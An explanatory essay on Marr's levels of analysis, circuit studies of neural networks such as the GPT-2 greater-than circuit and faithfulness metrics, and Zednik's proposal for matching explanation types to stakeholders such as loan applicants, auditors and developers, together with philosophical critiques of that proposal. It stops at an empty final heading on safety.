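# Marr's levels and what different stakeholders need explained about neural networks

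## What are Marr's levels, and what is a circuit study?

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of explanation for any system that processes information: what it computes and why, how it computes it, and which physical parts carry out the computation. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, developed them for the study of vision. Philosophers have since applied them to neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, not from instructions that someone wrote, and a person can have all of those numbers without being able to explain a single output.

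A circuit study is one way to explain how a neural network works. Researchers look inside the network for the small group of parts that produces one behaviour, such as completing a date sensibly. Whether the result helps someone depends on what they need explained. A developer who has to repair the model, a regulator, and an applicant who was denied a loan because of its output may each need a different explanation. In 2019 the philosopher Carlos Zednik proposed using Marr's levels to identify which one each of them needs.

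### The cash register

Marr set out the levels in his posthumous 1982 book *Vision*. His example was a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, the cash register does addition, which maps two numbers to one, such as 3 and 4 to 7, regardless of the numerals used to write them. This level also covers why the machine adds prices instead of, say, multiplying them. Marr's reason is that addition fits what shoppers accept as a fair way to combine prices. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should not change its price. The total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up, or on whether shoppers split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall.

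Marr called it a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. A shop that cubed its prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey every rule and charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. One further rule, that any number of one-cent sweets costs that number of cents, excludes such alternatives for prices in whole cents. This correction doesn't affect his argument that the reason for adding lies in the shop, and that nobody would find it by opening up the register.

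The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some things easier and others harder. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals, powers of two are easy to spot in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Cash registers usually work with Arabic numerals and carry digits. To add 27 and 15, the register adds 7 and 5 to get 12, keeps the 2, and carries the 1 to get 42. A binary machine adds 11011 and 1111 to get the same total, 101010. A child who starts at 27 and counts up fifteen steps also gets 42, using Arabic numerals but no carrying. Several algorithms can therefore perform the same computation, even within one notation.

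The implementational level describes the physical parts, such as the gears of a mechanical register or the transistors of an electronic one. Both can carry digits in the same way, as can a schoolchild with a pencil, so different physical systems can run the same algorithm. Marr also cites a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It played tic-tac-toe by the standard procedure that cannot lose.

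The levels constrain one another only loosely. Brains have about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so a procedure that suits a brain may suit a computer badly. But an answer at one level usually leaves many questions open at the next, so an explanation can be correct and still be at the wrong level to resolve what puzzles someone. Physical mechanism mostly explains the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb. But for the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, an account of the neurons would satisfy few people if it left out that the drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

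Marr gave most weight to the computational level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The number of levels mattered less to him than their later fame suggests. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) counted four, with separate levels for the mechanisms an algorithm uses and the hardware underneath them. The 1982 version puts two questions, what and why, into its top level, so Zednik gets four questions from three levels.

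### What is inside a neural network

Explaining a neural network resembles reverse-engineering a compiled program, a comparison that *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes from the researcher Chris Olah. The counterparts of a program's interacting variables are simple units, called neurons, that interact through weights. A weight is a number, fixed once training ends, that sets how much one unit's output counts in another unit's input. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, so it changes with every word of a prompt. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what the earlier ones have produced.

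Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each token's position. Every layer of a transformer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the next word will go. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as a sum, which in simplified form is:

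*activations after the layer = activations before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because the components only add to it, an experimenter can change what one head contributes without changing the other contributions to that layer. At the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Much of the classic work uses GPT-2 small, an old model that is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

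### How a circuit study proceeds

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and their connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine for finding one, which has changed little since. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, divide the network into components, intervene on the components to see which ones matter, and try to explain what those do. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) is a small, complete example.

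The behaviour they studied was completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by adding up the probability it gives to end years later than the start year and subtracting the total it gives to all the others, so 100% would be perfect and −100% perfectly wrong. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, which made the behaviour reliable enough to look for the circuit behind it.

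Next, Hanna and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy in which only the last two digits of the start year were changed to 01, so that 1732 became 1701. A good partner prompt differs only in the respect under study. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, that the partner prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment identifies the parts of the model that favour the right name over a random name, which is a narrower task than producing the right name. Likewise, both prompts in each of Hanna's pairs call for a two-digit year, so the experiment can miss whatever makes GPT-2 produce a year rather than some other word.

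Then comes activation patching, the basic intervention of the field. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it processes the partner prompt.
3. In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again, but at a single component the researchers put in the activation from the other run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

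When the patch goes into the original prompt, the component's effect is a subtraction:

*effect = score in the clean run − score in the patched run*

As a made-up example, suppose the score is 0.80 and patching one head lowers it to 0.50. The effect is 0.30, and the head evidently carries something that distinguishes 1732 from 1701. If the score stays at 0.80, the head may not contribute here, it may carry the same information for both prompts, or another component may compensate for the loss. Patching the partner's activation into the original run in this way tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Patching can also run the other way, with an activation from the original prompt going into the partner's run, to test whether the component is sufficient.

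Hanna and colleagues used a finer version called path patching, which changes what a component passes along one route and leaves its other routes alone. Working backwards from the output, they found that the MLPs of the last four layers and one attention head had the largest direct effects. But an MLP works on one position at a time, so something else had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. They patched the routes into the MLPs and found six more heads. The main version of the circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, out of 156 components.

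Searching by hand like this is slow, and researchers have since automated the search. It covers tens of thousands of connections, according to *MechRL* (2026), which uses a trained AI agent to do it. Conmy's program, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the score. Faster methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which are also used in training. Neither kind of program determines what the remaining components do.

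For that step, Hanna and colleagues first found that the heads drew on the start year at the end of the sentence. They then examined which tokens each component's output made more likely. The heads favoured the start year itself. The MLPs in two of the layers favoured the years after it, and the last MLP favoured roughly the first fifty of those. So the heads appear to bring 32 to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs appear to turn "32" into "more than 32".

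A whole MLP seldom has one recognisable job, so in more recent work researchers often train a substitute whose units, called features, tend to respond to a single concept. They then trace which features influence which others on one particular prompt. Barez and colleagues distinguish such single-prompt circuits from task-level ones like the year circuit, which average over many prompts. Features are easier to label than whole MLPs, but the substitute only approximates the original model, so the resulting circuit may miss part of the real mechanism.

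### Testing the circuit alone: faithfulness

The last step is to switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In the year study, the circuit's routes carried information from the real prompt while the rest of the model ran on the 01 version. The score was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the whole model. When the two inputs were swapped, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning that GPT-2 gave impossible end years more probability than possible ones.

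Faithfulness puts the first of those results into one number. In its simplest form it is a ratio:

*faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone ÷ score of the full model) × 100%*

The score can be the gap between the logit of the right answer and the logit of a wrong one. If the full model scores 3.5 and the circuit alone scores 3.0, faithfulness is 3.0 ÷ 3.5, or about 86%. The year circuit's faithfulness is about 89%. Faithfulness can exceed 100%, because some heads lower the right answer's logit, and a circuit without them can outscore the full model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found such heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Faithfulness is negative when the circuit alone gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

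The plain ratio gives a circuit credit for anything the model would do with every component switched off. Mueller and colleagues therefore subtract that baseline from both scores:

*faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline)*

In the invented example, the circuit scores 2.5 ÷ 3.0, or 83%, if the baseline is 0.5, but 67% if the baseline is 2.0.

The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and 1.0 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Yet the circuit doesn't behave much like the model on either prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found this kind of gap in the indirect-object circuit.

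"Switching off" a component is also ambiguous. Researchers may set its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a partner prompt. Zeroing also destroys information that every prompt in the set shares, which the other two methods mostly preserve. Wang's team replaced outputs with averages and reported a faithfulness score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the method on the same circuit, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero, so a faithfulness score means little unless the method is reported with it.

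Even a high score from a sensible procedure does not rule out a second circuit. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each alone would be perfectly faithful, so a researcher who found one could miss the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues report something similar in real models. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were and repeating each search three times. The circuits differed in their connections, but the researchers found no reliable sign in their tests that the circuits computed different things.

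## What does Zednik say each stakeholder needs to know?

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) defines opacity, lists the people who deal with an AI system, and uses Marr's levels to work out which knowledge each of them lacks. The argument is philosophical. It concerns what explanations should supply and includes no experiments with users. Zednik concludes that it is better to speak of many black box problems than of one, and that methods available at the time could already solve some of them.

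### Opaque to whom?

The definition comes from a debate about computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that simulations raise new problems for the philosophy of science, partly because they run through too many steps too quickly for a human to check them all. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on what the person knows, which varies between people and changes over time. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step to see that the theorem is justified, while another finds it so trivial that it could be left out.

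Humphreys also defines a stronger kind, essential opacity, for processes where a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes this impossibility to be practical, because people have limited time, money and computing power. Better tools for analysing a network let them do more with those resources.

Humphreys says only that the epistemically relevant elements depend on the kind of process. Zednik adds that an element, which may be a step between input and output, is epistemically relevant if someone can cite it to explain another element or the output. This is best read as meaning that the person could cite the element once they knew it. Taken literally, Zednik's wording also requires them to know it already, but then nobody could fail to know a relevant element and nothing would ever be opaque.

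"Explain" is deliberately loose here. An earlier draft of *Solving the Black Box Problem* uses billiards as an example. The eight ball moved because the cue ball hit it, its motion is a mathematical function of the cue ball's motion, and it ended up in the pocket because Johnny wanted to win and thought that sinking it was the way to do so. Zednik accepts all three as legitimate explanations, and which one helps depends on who is asking. To explain a neural network, someone might cite the magnetic state of the hardware, the weights, a category the network has learned, or a fact about the world outside it. Developers can normally look up every weight, but Zednik observes that they are often the first to ask for a further explanation. Many other people would have no use for the weights.

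Humphreys' definition is all-or-nothing, since a process is opaque to anyone who lacks even one relevant element. Zednik's remedy requires only an appropriate set of elements, and the person's purposes determine what is appropriate. The philosopher Claus Beisbart has since proposed treating opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This makes methods easier to compare, but it measures difficulty for humans in general, whereas Zednik's argument depends on differences between people.

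### The people around a loan

Zednik takes the list of stakeholders from *Interpretable to Whom?*, a 2018 workshop paper by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues. The paper distinguishes six roles that someone can have in relation to an AI system. Zednik also adopts one of its examples, a system that helps a lender assess applicants. In training, the system learned how earlier applicants' incomes, ages and home addresses related to whether they repaid their loans. Given a new applicant's details, it produces a number that Zednik calls the RISK value.

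Developers build and maintain this system. The operator is a bank teller who enters an applicant's details and reads the number the system returns. The deployer is a back-office employee who uses the number to decide on the loan. The affected person is the applicant, and the data-subjects are earlier applicants whose records are in the training data. The examiners are auditors and regulators, who check whether the system complies with rules on matters such as privacy, discrimination and fraud.

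One person can have several of these roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is its operator, its deployer and the person affected. When a defendant appeals a bail decision that a judge made with the help of such a system, the defendant's lawyers become examiners. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves who the deployer is when a doctor consults a diagnostic system. The doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient makes the final decision about whether to have it.

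People in different roles can also want incompatible things. An applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who know this could manipulate their scores.

Tomsett and colleagues separate explanations of a system's outputs from transparency, meaning information about its internal workings and training data. They say developers and examiners need both, deployers mainly need explanations, and data-subjects need only transparency, because they don't see the outputs unless they also operate the system. Zednik keeps the six roles but replaces this two-way division with four questions.

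### Four questions about one number

The questions are Marr's, although the abstract of the journal version, *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), refers only to accounts of explanation in cognitive science. Zednik has several reasons for borrowing from the study of the mind. One is that brains and trained networks both turn inputs into outputs, and nobody knows exactly how either does it. Another is that Marr's cash register example includes most of the same roles. Cashiers operate the register, customers are affected by it, engineers build and maintain it, and tax auditors examine it. Only the data-subjects are missing. Zednik's main reason is that Marr's account has enough parts to capture how people differ in what they need to know.

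A what-question asks which outputs the system gives for which inputs. Zednik writes this as a transition function, *f*, from input states to output states. For the loan system:

*f*(INCOME, D.O.B., HOME_ADDRESS) = RISK

For one applicant, RISK might be 0.794. A complete answer to the what-question would give its value for every possible combination of inputs.

The capital letters stand for variables inside the system, which represent things outside it: a person's actual income, date of birth and address, and the actual risk that this person won't repay. These things are also related, because people in some circumstances default more often than people in others. Zednik calls this regularity in the world *f′* ("f prime"). Answering a why-question means showing which regularity the system's behaviour tracks, by showing that *f* corresponds to some *f′*. If RISK rises as INCOME falls, and people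 with low incomes do default more often, then that regularity and the applicant's low income may together be part of the reason for the 0.794.

Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story that shows why the two questions need separate answers. A neural network learned to distinguish photographs of friendly tanks from those of enemy tanks. But all the friendly tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Its answers on those photographs were correct, so *f* matched a regularity about tanks and one about clouds equally well. A photograph of a friendly tank under a grey sky would distinguish the two.

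Zednik's why-question is narrower than Marr's. Marr explained why a cash register adds by appealing to what shoppers accept as fair. Zednik cites Marr's idea that a behaviour should be appropriate to its environment, but asks only which regularity the behaviour tracks. A lender's system could track a real regularity and still be an unfair way to decide who gets a loan.

How-questions concern what happens between the input and the output. An answer lists the intermediate states, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the transitions between them. Zednik imagines an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme. A bank employee might notice nothing unusual about this person, but the system might combine several facts about them into a learned category that roughly means "foolhardy", and then derive a high RISK value from it. A developer who knew about this intermediate state could change it, or change its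 influence on the output. Zednik warns against confusing the steps a trained network goes through when it assesses an applicant with the learning algorithm that set its weights.

Where-questions are about which physical components, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, carry out those steps. Zednik gives cases in which these questions matter, though they are easy to ignore when a system runs on standard hardware. Some self-driving cars process images on specialised chips modelled on nerve cells, and someone has to choose, maintain and repair those chips. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover the data the car was processing just beforehand, even if the system no longer runs.

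Zednik then assigns the questions to the roles:

| Role | In the loan example | Question | What this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller | What | That the date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD, and that RISK is the value to pass on |
| Deployer | Back-office employee | Why | That 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
| Affected person | Applicant | Why | Which factors, such as a low income, contributed to the decision |
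| Data-subject | Earlier applicant | Why | Which of their personal data the training data contain |
| Auditor or regulator | Lawyer or regulatory body | Why; in one passage also how | Whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with high risk |
| Developer (software) | Software engineer | How | Which variables lie between input and output, and how to change them |
| Developer (hardware) | Hardware engineer | Where | Which physical components store and process the data |

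Some of these are odd examples of why-questions. In ordinary English, the back-office employee is asking what 0.794 means, and the earlier applicant is asking which records the lender has. Zednik counts both as why-questions because the answers refer to people and their circumstances, whereas an operator's answer would refer to the system's variables. Two people who ask "why" in this sense may therefore want quite different information.

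The table also simplifies the where-questions. A system "in the cloud" runs on computers in a particular country, and countries regulate data differently. Applicants and data-subjects may therefore want to know where a lender keeps their data, and regulators may want to know whether the data have crossed a border.

Zednik supports the entries for applicants and data-subjects by citing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. On Zednik's reading, it entitles data-subjects to know which personal information a system represents, and it may entitle affected people to know which factors contributed to a decision. It does not entitle either group to know how the system represents or processes them. Zednik acknowledges that legal scholars dispute whether the law contains a right to explanation at all. Zednik finds the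 law's division compelling because people's data belong to them, whereas the data structures and processes belong to the company. That is a reason to limit what a company has to disclose, but it doesn't determine what an applicant would have to know to contest a refusal.

### Looking out instead of in

If Zednik is right, most of the stakeholders in the table don't need an explanation of the network's internal workings. They should be "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned its behaviour or the one in which it now operates. Only how- and where-questions require looking inside the network. This is the most surprising part of the proposal, because the black box metaphor suggests that the remedy is to open the box.

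An auditor checking for discrimination against foreign-born applicants may need to look outside the system. Zednik's example inputs are income, date of birth and home address, but not place of birth. If the lender never records place of birth, *f* has no variable for it, and even a complete list of inputs and outputs would not include it. The system might still give foreign-born applicants higher RISK values, because many of them live in neighbourhoods that it treats as risky. The auditor could find this out only with information about the applicants that the system never had.

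In a hypothetical audit, foreign-born applicants might have an average RISK value of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for other applicants with the same incomes. The auditor could calculate both averages without seeing the network's weights. The gap would be a reason to investigate further, but the auditor would still have to check whether another difference between the groups, such as age, explained it.

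Zednik allows "the environment" to mean either the one that supplied the training data or the one in which people use the system. These can differ. For example, a link between an address and missed payments may have been real among the earlier applicants but have disappeared since, perhaps because the neighbourhood has changed. Someone who asks why an applicant received a high score today may need to know about both environments.

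Zednik is inconsistent about which questions examiners (auditors and regulators) ask. In the section of the revised preprint that assigns questions to roles, Zednik assigns them why-questions, but the preprint's conclusion refers to developers' and examiners' questions about how the system works. In the earlier draft's conclusion, examiners are among the people who ask why, and only developers ask how. Zednik therefore made the change in the revision, and gives no argument for it there.

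Tomsett and colleagues say that examiners need transparency about a system's internals as well as explanations of its outputs. Their examiners include people who test a system's safety before release and people who investigate what it did afterwards. An investigator may want to change one detail of an old application and see whether the decision changes, which works only if the system still responds as it did at the time. If the system keeps learning, preserving its past behavior for such tests could take a lot of resources.

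How useful circuits are to an auditor depends on whether auditors ask only why or also how. If they ask only why, a comparison of RISK values like the invented one might be enough. If they also ask how, they need evidence about intermediate steps, which researchers look for when they trace a circuit.

### Heatmaps, feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers

Zednik wrote before the circuit studies of GPT-2 small, and tried the four questions out on methods that were current in 2018.

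An input heatmap highlights the parts of an input that were most responsible for the output. One method for making heatmaps, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output. At each layer, it uses the weights and activations to calculate how much each unit contributed to the activity in the layer after it. At the input layer, this gives each pixel a score, and the scores form the heatmap. Zednik's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. In one heatmap, the highlighted pixels look like a 2 and not like a 7, which suggests that the network output "2" because the image shows a 2.

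Such a map gives operators a detailed answer to a what-question. If the RISK value looks too high and the date of birth contributed most to it, the teller should check that the date is in the right format before checking the surname for misspellings. Developers can use a map to find parts of the input that the system could ignore, which would save memory. Hackers can use one to work out which small change to an input will produce a very different output.

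Zednik also thinks that heatmaps can answer why-questions, but only if people can recognise what the highlighted parts show. In the tank story, a heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds, which would have been useful to an officer deciding whether to fire, a court examining the decision afterwards, and the tank crews. The network may never have existed, so this example illustrates the idea without testing it. However, networks often pick up on regularities too subtle for people to recognise or name, and a heatmap of one of those may not show anything recognisable.

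Layer-wise relevance propagation also complicates the advice to look outside the network. The applicant or the court may learn something about the world from the map, but the method calculates the map from the network's own weights and activations.

When heatmaps fail, Zednik suggests simplifying *f*. A method known as LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the function with a simple weighted sum that behaves similarly for inputs close to the one in question. For an invented applicant with an income of $21,200, the approximation might be:

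RISK ≈ 0.9 − 0.005 × (income in thousands of dollars)

This gives 0.794, and the applicant can see from it that another $10,000 a year would lower the value by about 0.05. For someone who earns $200,000, it gives −0.1, which is meaningless as a risk. Zednik likewise cautions that such approximations hold only for a limited range of inputs and may misrepresent the system.

How-questions need other methods. One is to look for feature detectors, which are variables inside the network that respond to some recognisable feature. Zednik requires such a variable to be sensitive, responding reliably when the feature is present. It must also be relatively unique, meaning that no other intermediate variable is similarly sensitive to the feature. Finally, it must be causally efficacious, meaning that it significantly influences the output, so a unit that responded to every tree but had no effect on the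 output would not qualify.

The example comes from David Bau and colleagues, who in 2018 studied networks that generate realistic pictures of scenes such as churches. They found groups of units that corresponded to trees. Switching those units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, without spoiling the rest of the image. They also found units that caused visual flaws, and removed the flaws by switching those units off. Zednik regards this as a good answer to a how-question because it let the researchers repair the network, which is what developers need to do. If the units were few and each ran on its own piece of specialised hardware, the same finding would also answer a where-question.

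Often, though, the information is spread over a whole layer rather than held in a small group of units. Researchers can then use a diagnostic classifier, a second network that takes the first one's activations as its input, to find out what information they contain. In 2018, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues used such classifiers on networks that had learned to evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One obvious strategy is to work out each bracket as it closes, which gives an intermediate result of 2 − 3 = −1 after reading the 3. Another is to keep a running total and flip the signs where the brackets require it, which gives 5 − 2 = 3 and then 3 + 3 = 6 at the same point. Both strategies end at −1, so you can't tell from the final answer which one a network uses. The classifiers' readings fitted the running total better.

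Zednik's verdict on this method is mixed. It works on information that is spread out, and it can trace something like the program the network runs. But the researchers have to guess the possible programs in advance, and it is unclear how anyone would use the result to change the network's behaviour. This also makes the result weaker evidence about how the network works, because a classifier may read a 6 from the activations even if the network never uses that 6 in its next step. Activation patching avoids this weakness because it intervenes on the activations.

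In the earlier draft, Zednik concludes that heatmaps and LIME can serve operators, deployers, examiners, applicants and data-subjects, while feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers mostly serve developers. These judgments rest on what the methods can reveal in principle and in a few published demonstrations. Nobody had tested whether a heatmap helped a bank teller or a rejected applicant. The methods all work best when a network's variables stand for things that people recognise. When the variables don't, Zednik expects that laypeople may have to rely on specialists, such as expert witnesses in court.

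### From a philosopher's proposal to technical standards

Researchers still disagree about how to judge an explanation when its audience matters. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that the usual measures, such as faithfulness, describe how an explanation relates to the model but reveal little about how it relates to the question someone asked. A chart of the most influential inputs may satisfy a developer but not a regulator.

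Standards bodies have adopted the general idea that explanations should suit particular stakeholders. Zednik co-wrote DIN SPEC 92001-3, a guide to explainability that the German standards institute DIN published in 2023. It covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and considers what opacity means for different stakeholders. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 6254, followed in 2025. It describes methods for meeting the explanatory aims of stakeholders, including academia, industry, policymakers and end users. This list is coarser than the six roles, and "end users" could include both the teller who enters a loan application and the applicant.

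## Does a person's role settle which explanation they need?

By matching roles to questions, Zednik assumes that people in the same role need the same kind of knowledge and that the four questions cover everything they need. Critics have challenged both assumptions. Current language models add a further difficulty because, unlike a loan system, they don't have a single task.

### One user, seven questions

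In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, a curious user with no special training whose spam filter marks an email as spam. She might ask why the filter classified this email as spam, why it disagrees with her, how it tells spam from other mail, how it works in general, or whether it works like her previous filter. Two more questions, which differ only slightly, are about what distinguishes spam from other email in the first place. Alice's role is the same for all seven questions. Renftle and colleagues claim that each would be reasonable, not that real users ask them all.

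Even the first of these can be read in more than one way. If Alice wants an explanation that would have worked before the filter classified the email, she needs to know something about how the filter behaves in general, for example that it goes by the sender's domain. If she wants one afterwards, someone can change a few words of the email until the filter lets it through, and the words they had to change are the explanation.

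Harini Suresh and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers describe what stakeholders know separately from what they need, instead of inferring both from a role. Loan applicants, for example, may include both a statistician and someone who has never had a bank account. In the same year, Markus Langer and colleagues kept broad classes of stakeholder but gave each class several aims. According to Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, the deployers in Langer's scheme want people to accept the system and want to comply with the law. An explanation that reassures customers may not help prove compliance.

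Zednik concedes in a footnote that people in the same role differ in background knowledge, training and preferences, but sets these differences aside. This is easier to defend than it looks, because his claim covers only what people must know to do what their role requires, not everything they are curious about. It also isn't surprising that Alice has several questions, because she has several roles. She operates the filter, acts on its output and is affected by it.

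Differences in knowledge may also change only how someone should present an answer. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with the philosopher Juan Durán that the structure of an explanation differs from the practice of giving explanations to people. The statistician and the newcomer to banking may need different words, and perhaps different amounts of detail, to learn the same fact, that a low income raised their RISK value.

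Differences in aims are harder to set aside. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know which of her circumstances she could change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know how the system treats people like her compared with others. Both are affected people asking why in Zednik's sense, but the other's answer wouldn't help either of them much. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, hold that in general a single phenomenon can have several explanations, and that whether one succeeds depends on the aims of the people giving and seeking it.

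Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, doubts that stakeholders are the right place to start. The immediate aim of an explanation may be to help someone understand part of a model, but Boge thinks the ultimate aim depends on where people use the model. In medicine, that aim is to save lives, or to have patients consent to the most reliable treatment. The organisers of one conference asked attendees to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% chance of the patient dying, and a robot surgeon, with a 2% chance. Nobody knew how the robot operated, and nobody could ask. All but one chose the human. In hiring, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible. If a system ranks a candidate last because she is a Black woman, and an employee in human resources can see that this was the reason, the employee is answerable for rejecting her.

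A patient and a job candidate are both affected people but need different explanations, so Boge's examples count against the idea that a person's role alone determines which explanation they need. Context alone doesn't determine it either. In hiring, the employee needs the explanation before the decision, to avoid discriminating, while the candidate needs it afterwards, to challenge the result. Janiesch, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) treat the quality of an explanation as dependent on goals, stakeholders and context.

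People can also lack the same knowledge for different reasons. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, distinguishes three types of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, a person may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the system may be so complex that even its developers don't know why it works. An applicant may face all three at once. Disclosure would remove the first obstacle and a plainer explanation might remove the second, but the third requires research. The four questions identify what the applicant doesn't know, but not which of these obstacles is the reason.

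Philosophers disagree about how broadly to use the word "opacity". Beisbart (2026) says it can be an umbrella term for many difficulties with machine learning, or it can refer to one specific problem that helps explain them. Zednik's use is closer to the umbrella term. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard starts from the network instead of the person, and traces each of two kinds of opacity to a single property of such networks. These approaches are compatible, because a property of the network can explain why nobody has a certain piece of knowledge, while a person's purposes determine whether they need it.

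### A regularity is not a justification

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives the example of Nora, a competent job candidate whom an algorithm rejected on the basis of her CV. Kasirzadeh divides a full explanation of the rejection into five parts: the training data, the learning process, the function the system learned, how it represents Nora, and its result for her. Most methods address only the learned function or the result. They might show that Nora's short stays in earlier jobs lowered her score, or compare her with Aron, who got the position with a very similar CV but longer stays in his jobs.

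If people with short stays really do perform worse, Nora then has an answer to Zednik's why-question. She could accept that answer and still object. Perhaps she left two jobs to care for a sick parent and thinks it unfair to count that against her. Somebody decided to predict performance from CVs, and chose which facts about candidates the system would use and what it would optimise. Kasirzadeh argues that such decisions involve value judgments that nobody can eliminate. An account that matches methods to what stakeholders need to know therefore gives people like Nora too little to engage critically with the decision.

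Kasirzadeh also objects that the six roles leave out ethicists, policymakers, and social and political scientists, all of whom assess explanations of AI systems. Zednik could count some of them as examiners, such as a policymaker who writes rules for lenders, but a political scientist who studies how automated lending affects a city would not fit that role easily.

Fleisher uses the term normative explanation for the justification that people may be owed when an AI system affects them. The rest of Fleisher's account is based on understanding, which is a separate matter. A system is explainable, on this account, when it comes with an explanation that puts stakeholders in a position to understand why it made a decision. As Knoks and Raleigh summarise Fleisher's view, a person who understands must believe a true statement and also be able to use the information about causes, for instance to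 work out what would have changed the result. Nora could do this and still lack a justification. If the company owes her one, Fleisher thinks it may also have a moral obligation to reduce the system's opacity.

A why-answer can fail even before anyone asks about justification. Fleisher expects many of the features that networks track to look "inscrutable or gerrymandered" to people. An applicant who learned that her score depended on such a feature would have a correct answer but might still not understand why she got that score.

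Yao's remedy is to add a social level to Marr's three. This level concerns whether a model is suited to the role people have given it, which is separate from whether it works as designed. Yao compares this to a prescription. If a patient got the wrong medicine, learning that a doctor prescribed it doesn't help much, because the doctor may have misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument. But if the question is whether that person was allowed to prescribe at all, what matters is that they are a doctor.

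Yao's version of the algorithmic level is less useful here because it consists of the model's architecture. Two networks with the same architecture can learn different procedures, so naming the architecture doesn't answer Zednik's how-question.

A smaller fix is to return to Marr's wider why-question, which included what shoppers accept as fair. The objection therefore counts more against Zednik's version than against Marr's levels. Even the wider question would give Nora only part of the explanation she needs, because explaining what people accept as fair doesn't show that they are right.

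The best defence of the narrower question is that a justification has to start from the facts. Applicants who don't know that their address raised their score can't argue that it shouldn't have. No study of the network could supply the rest of what they want, because the lender has to give and defend its own reasons for basing loans on predicted defaults.

### Safety and the system as a whole

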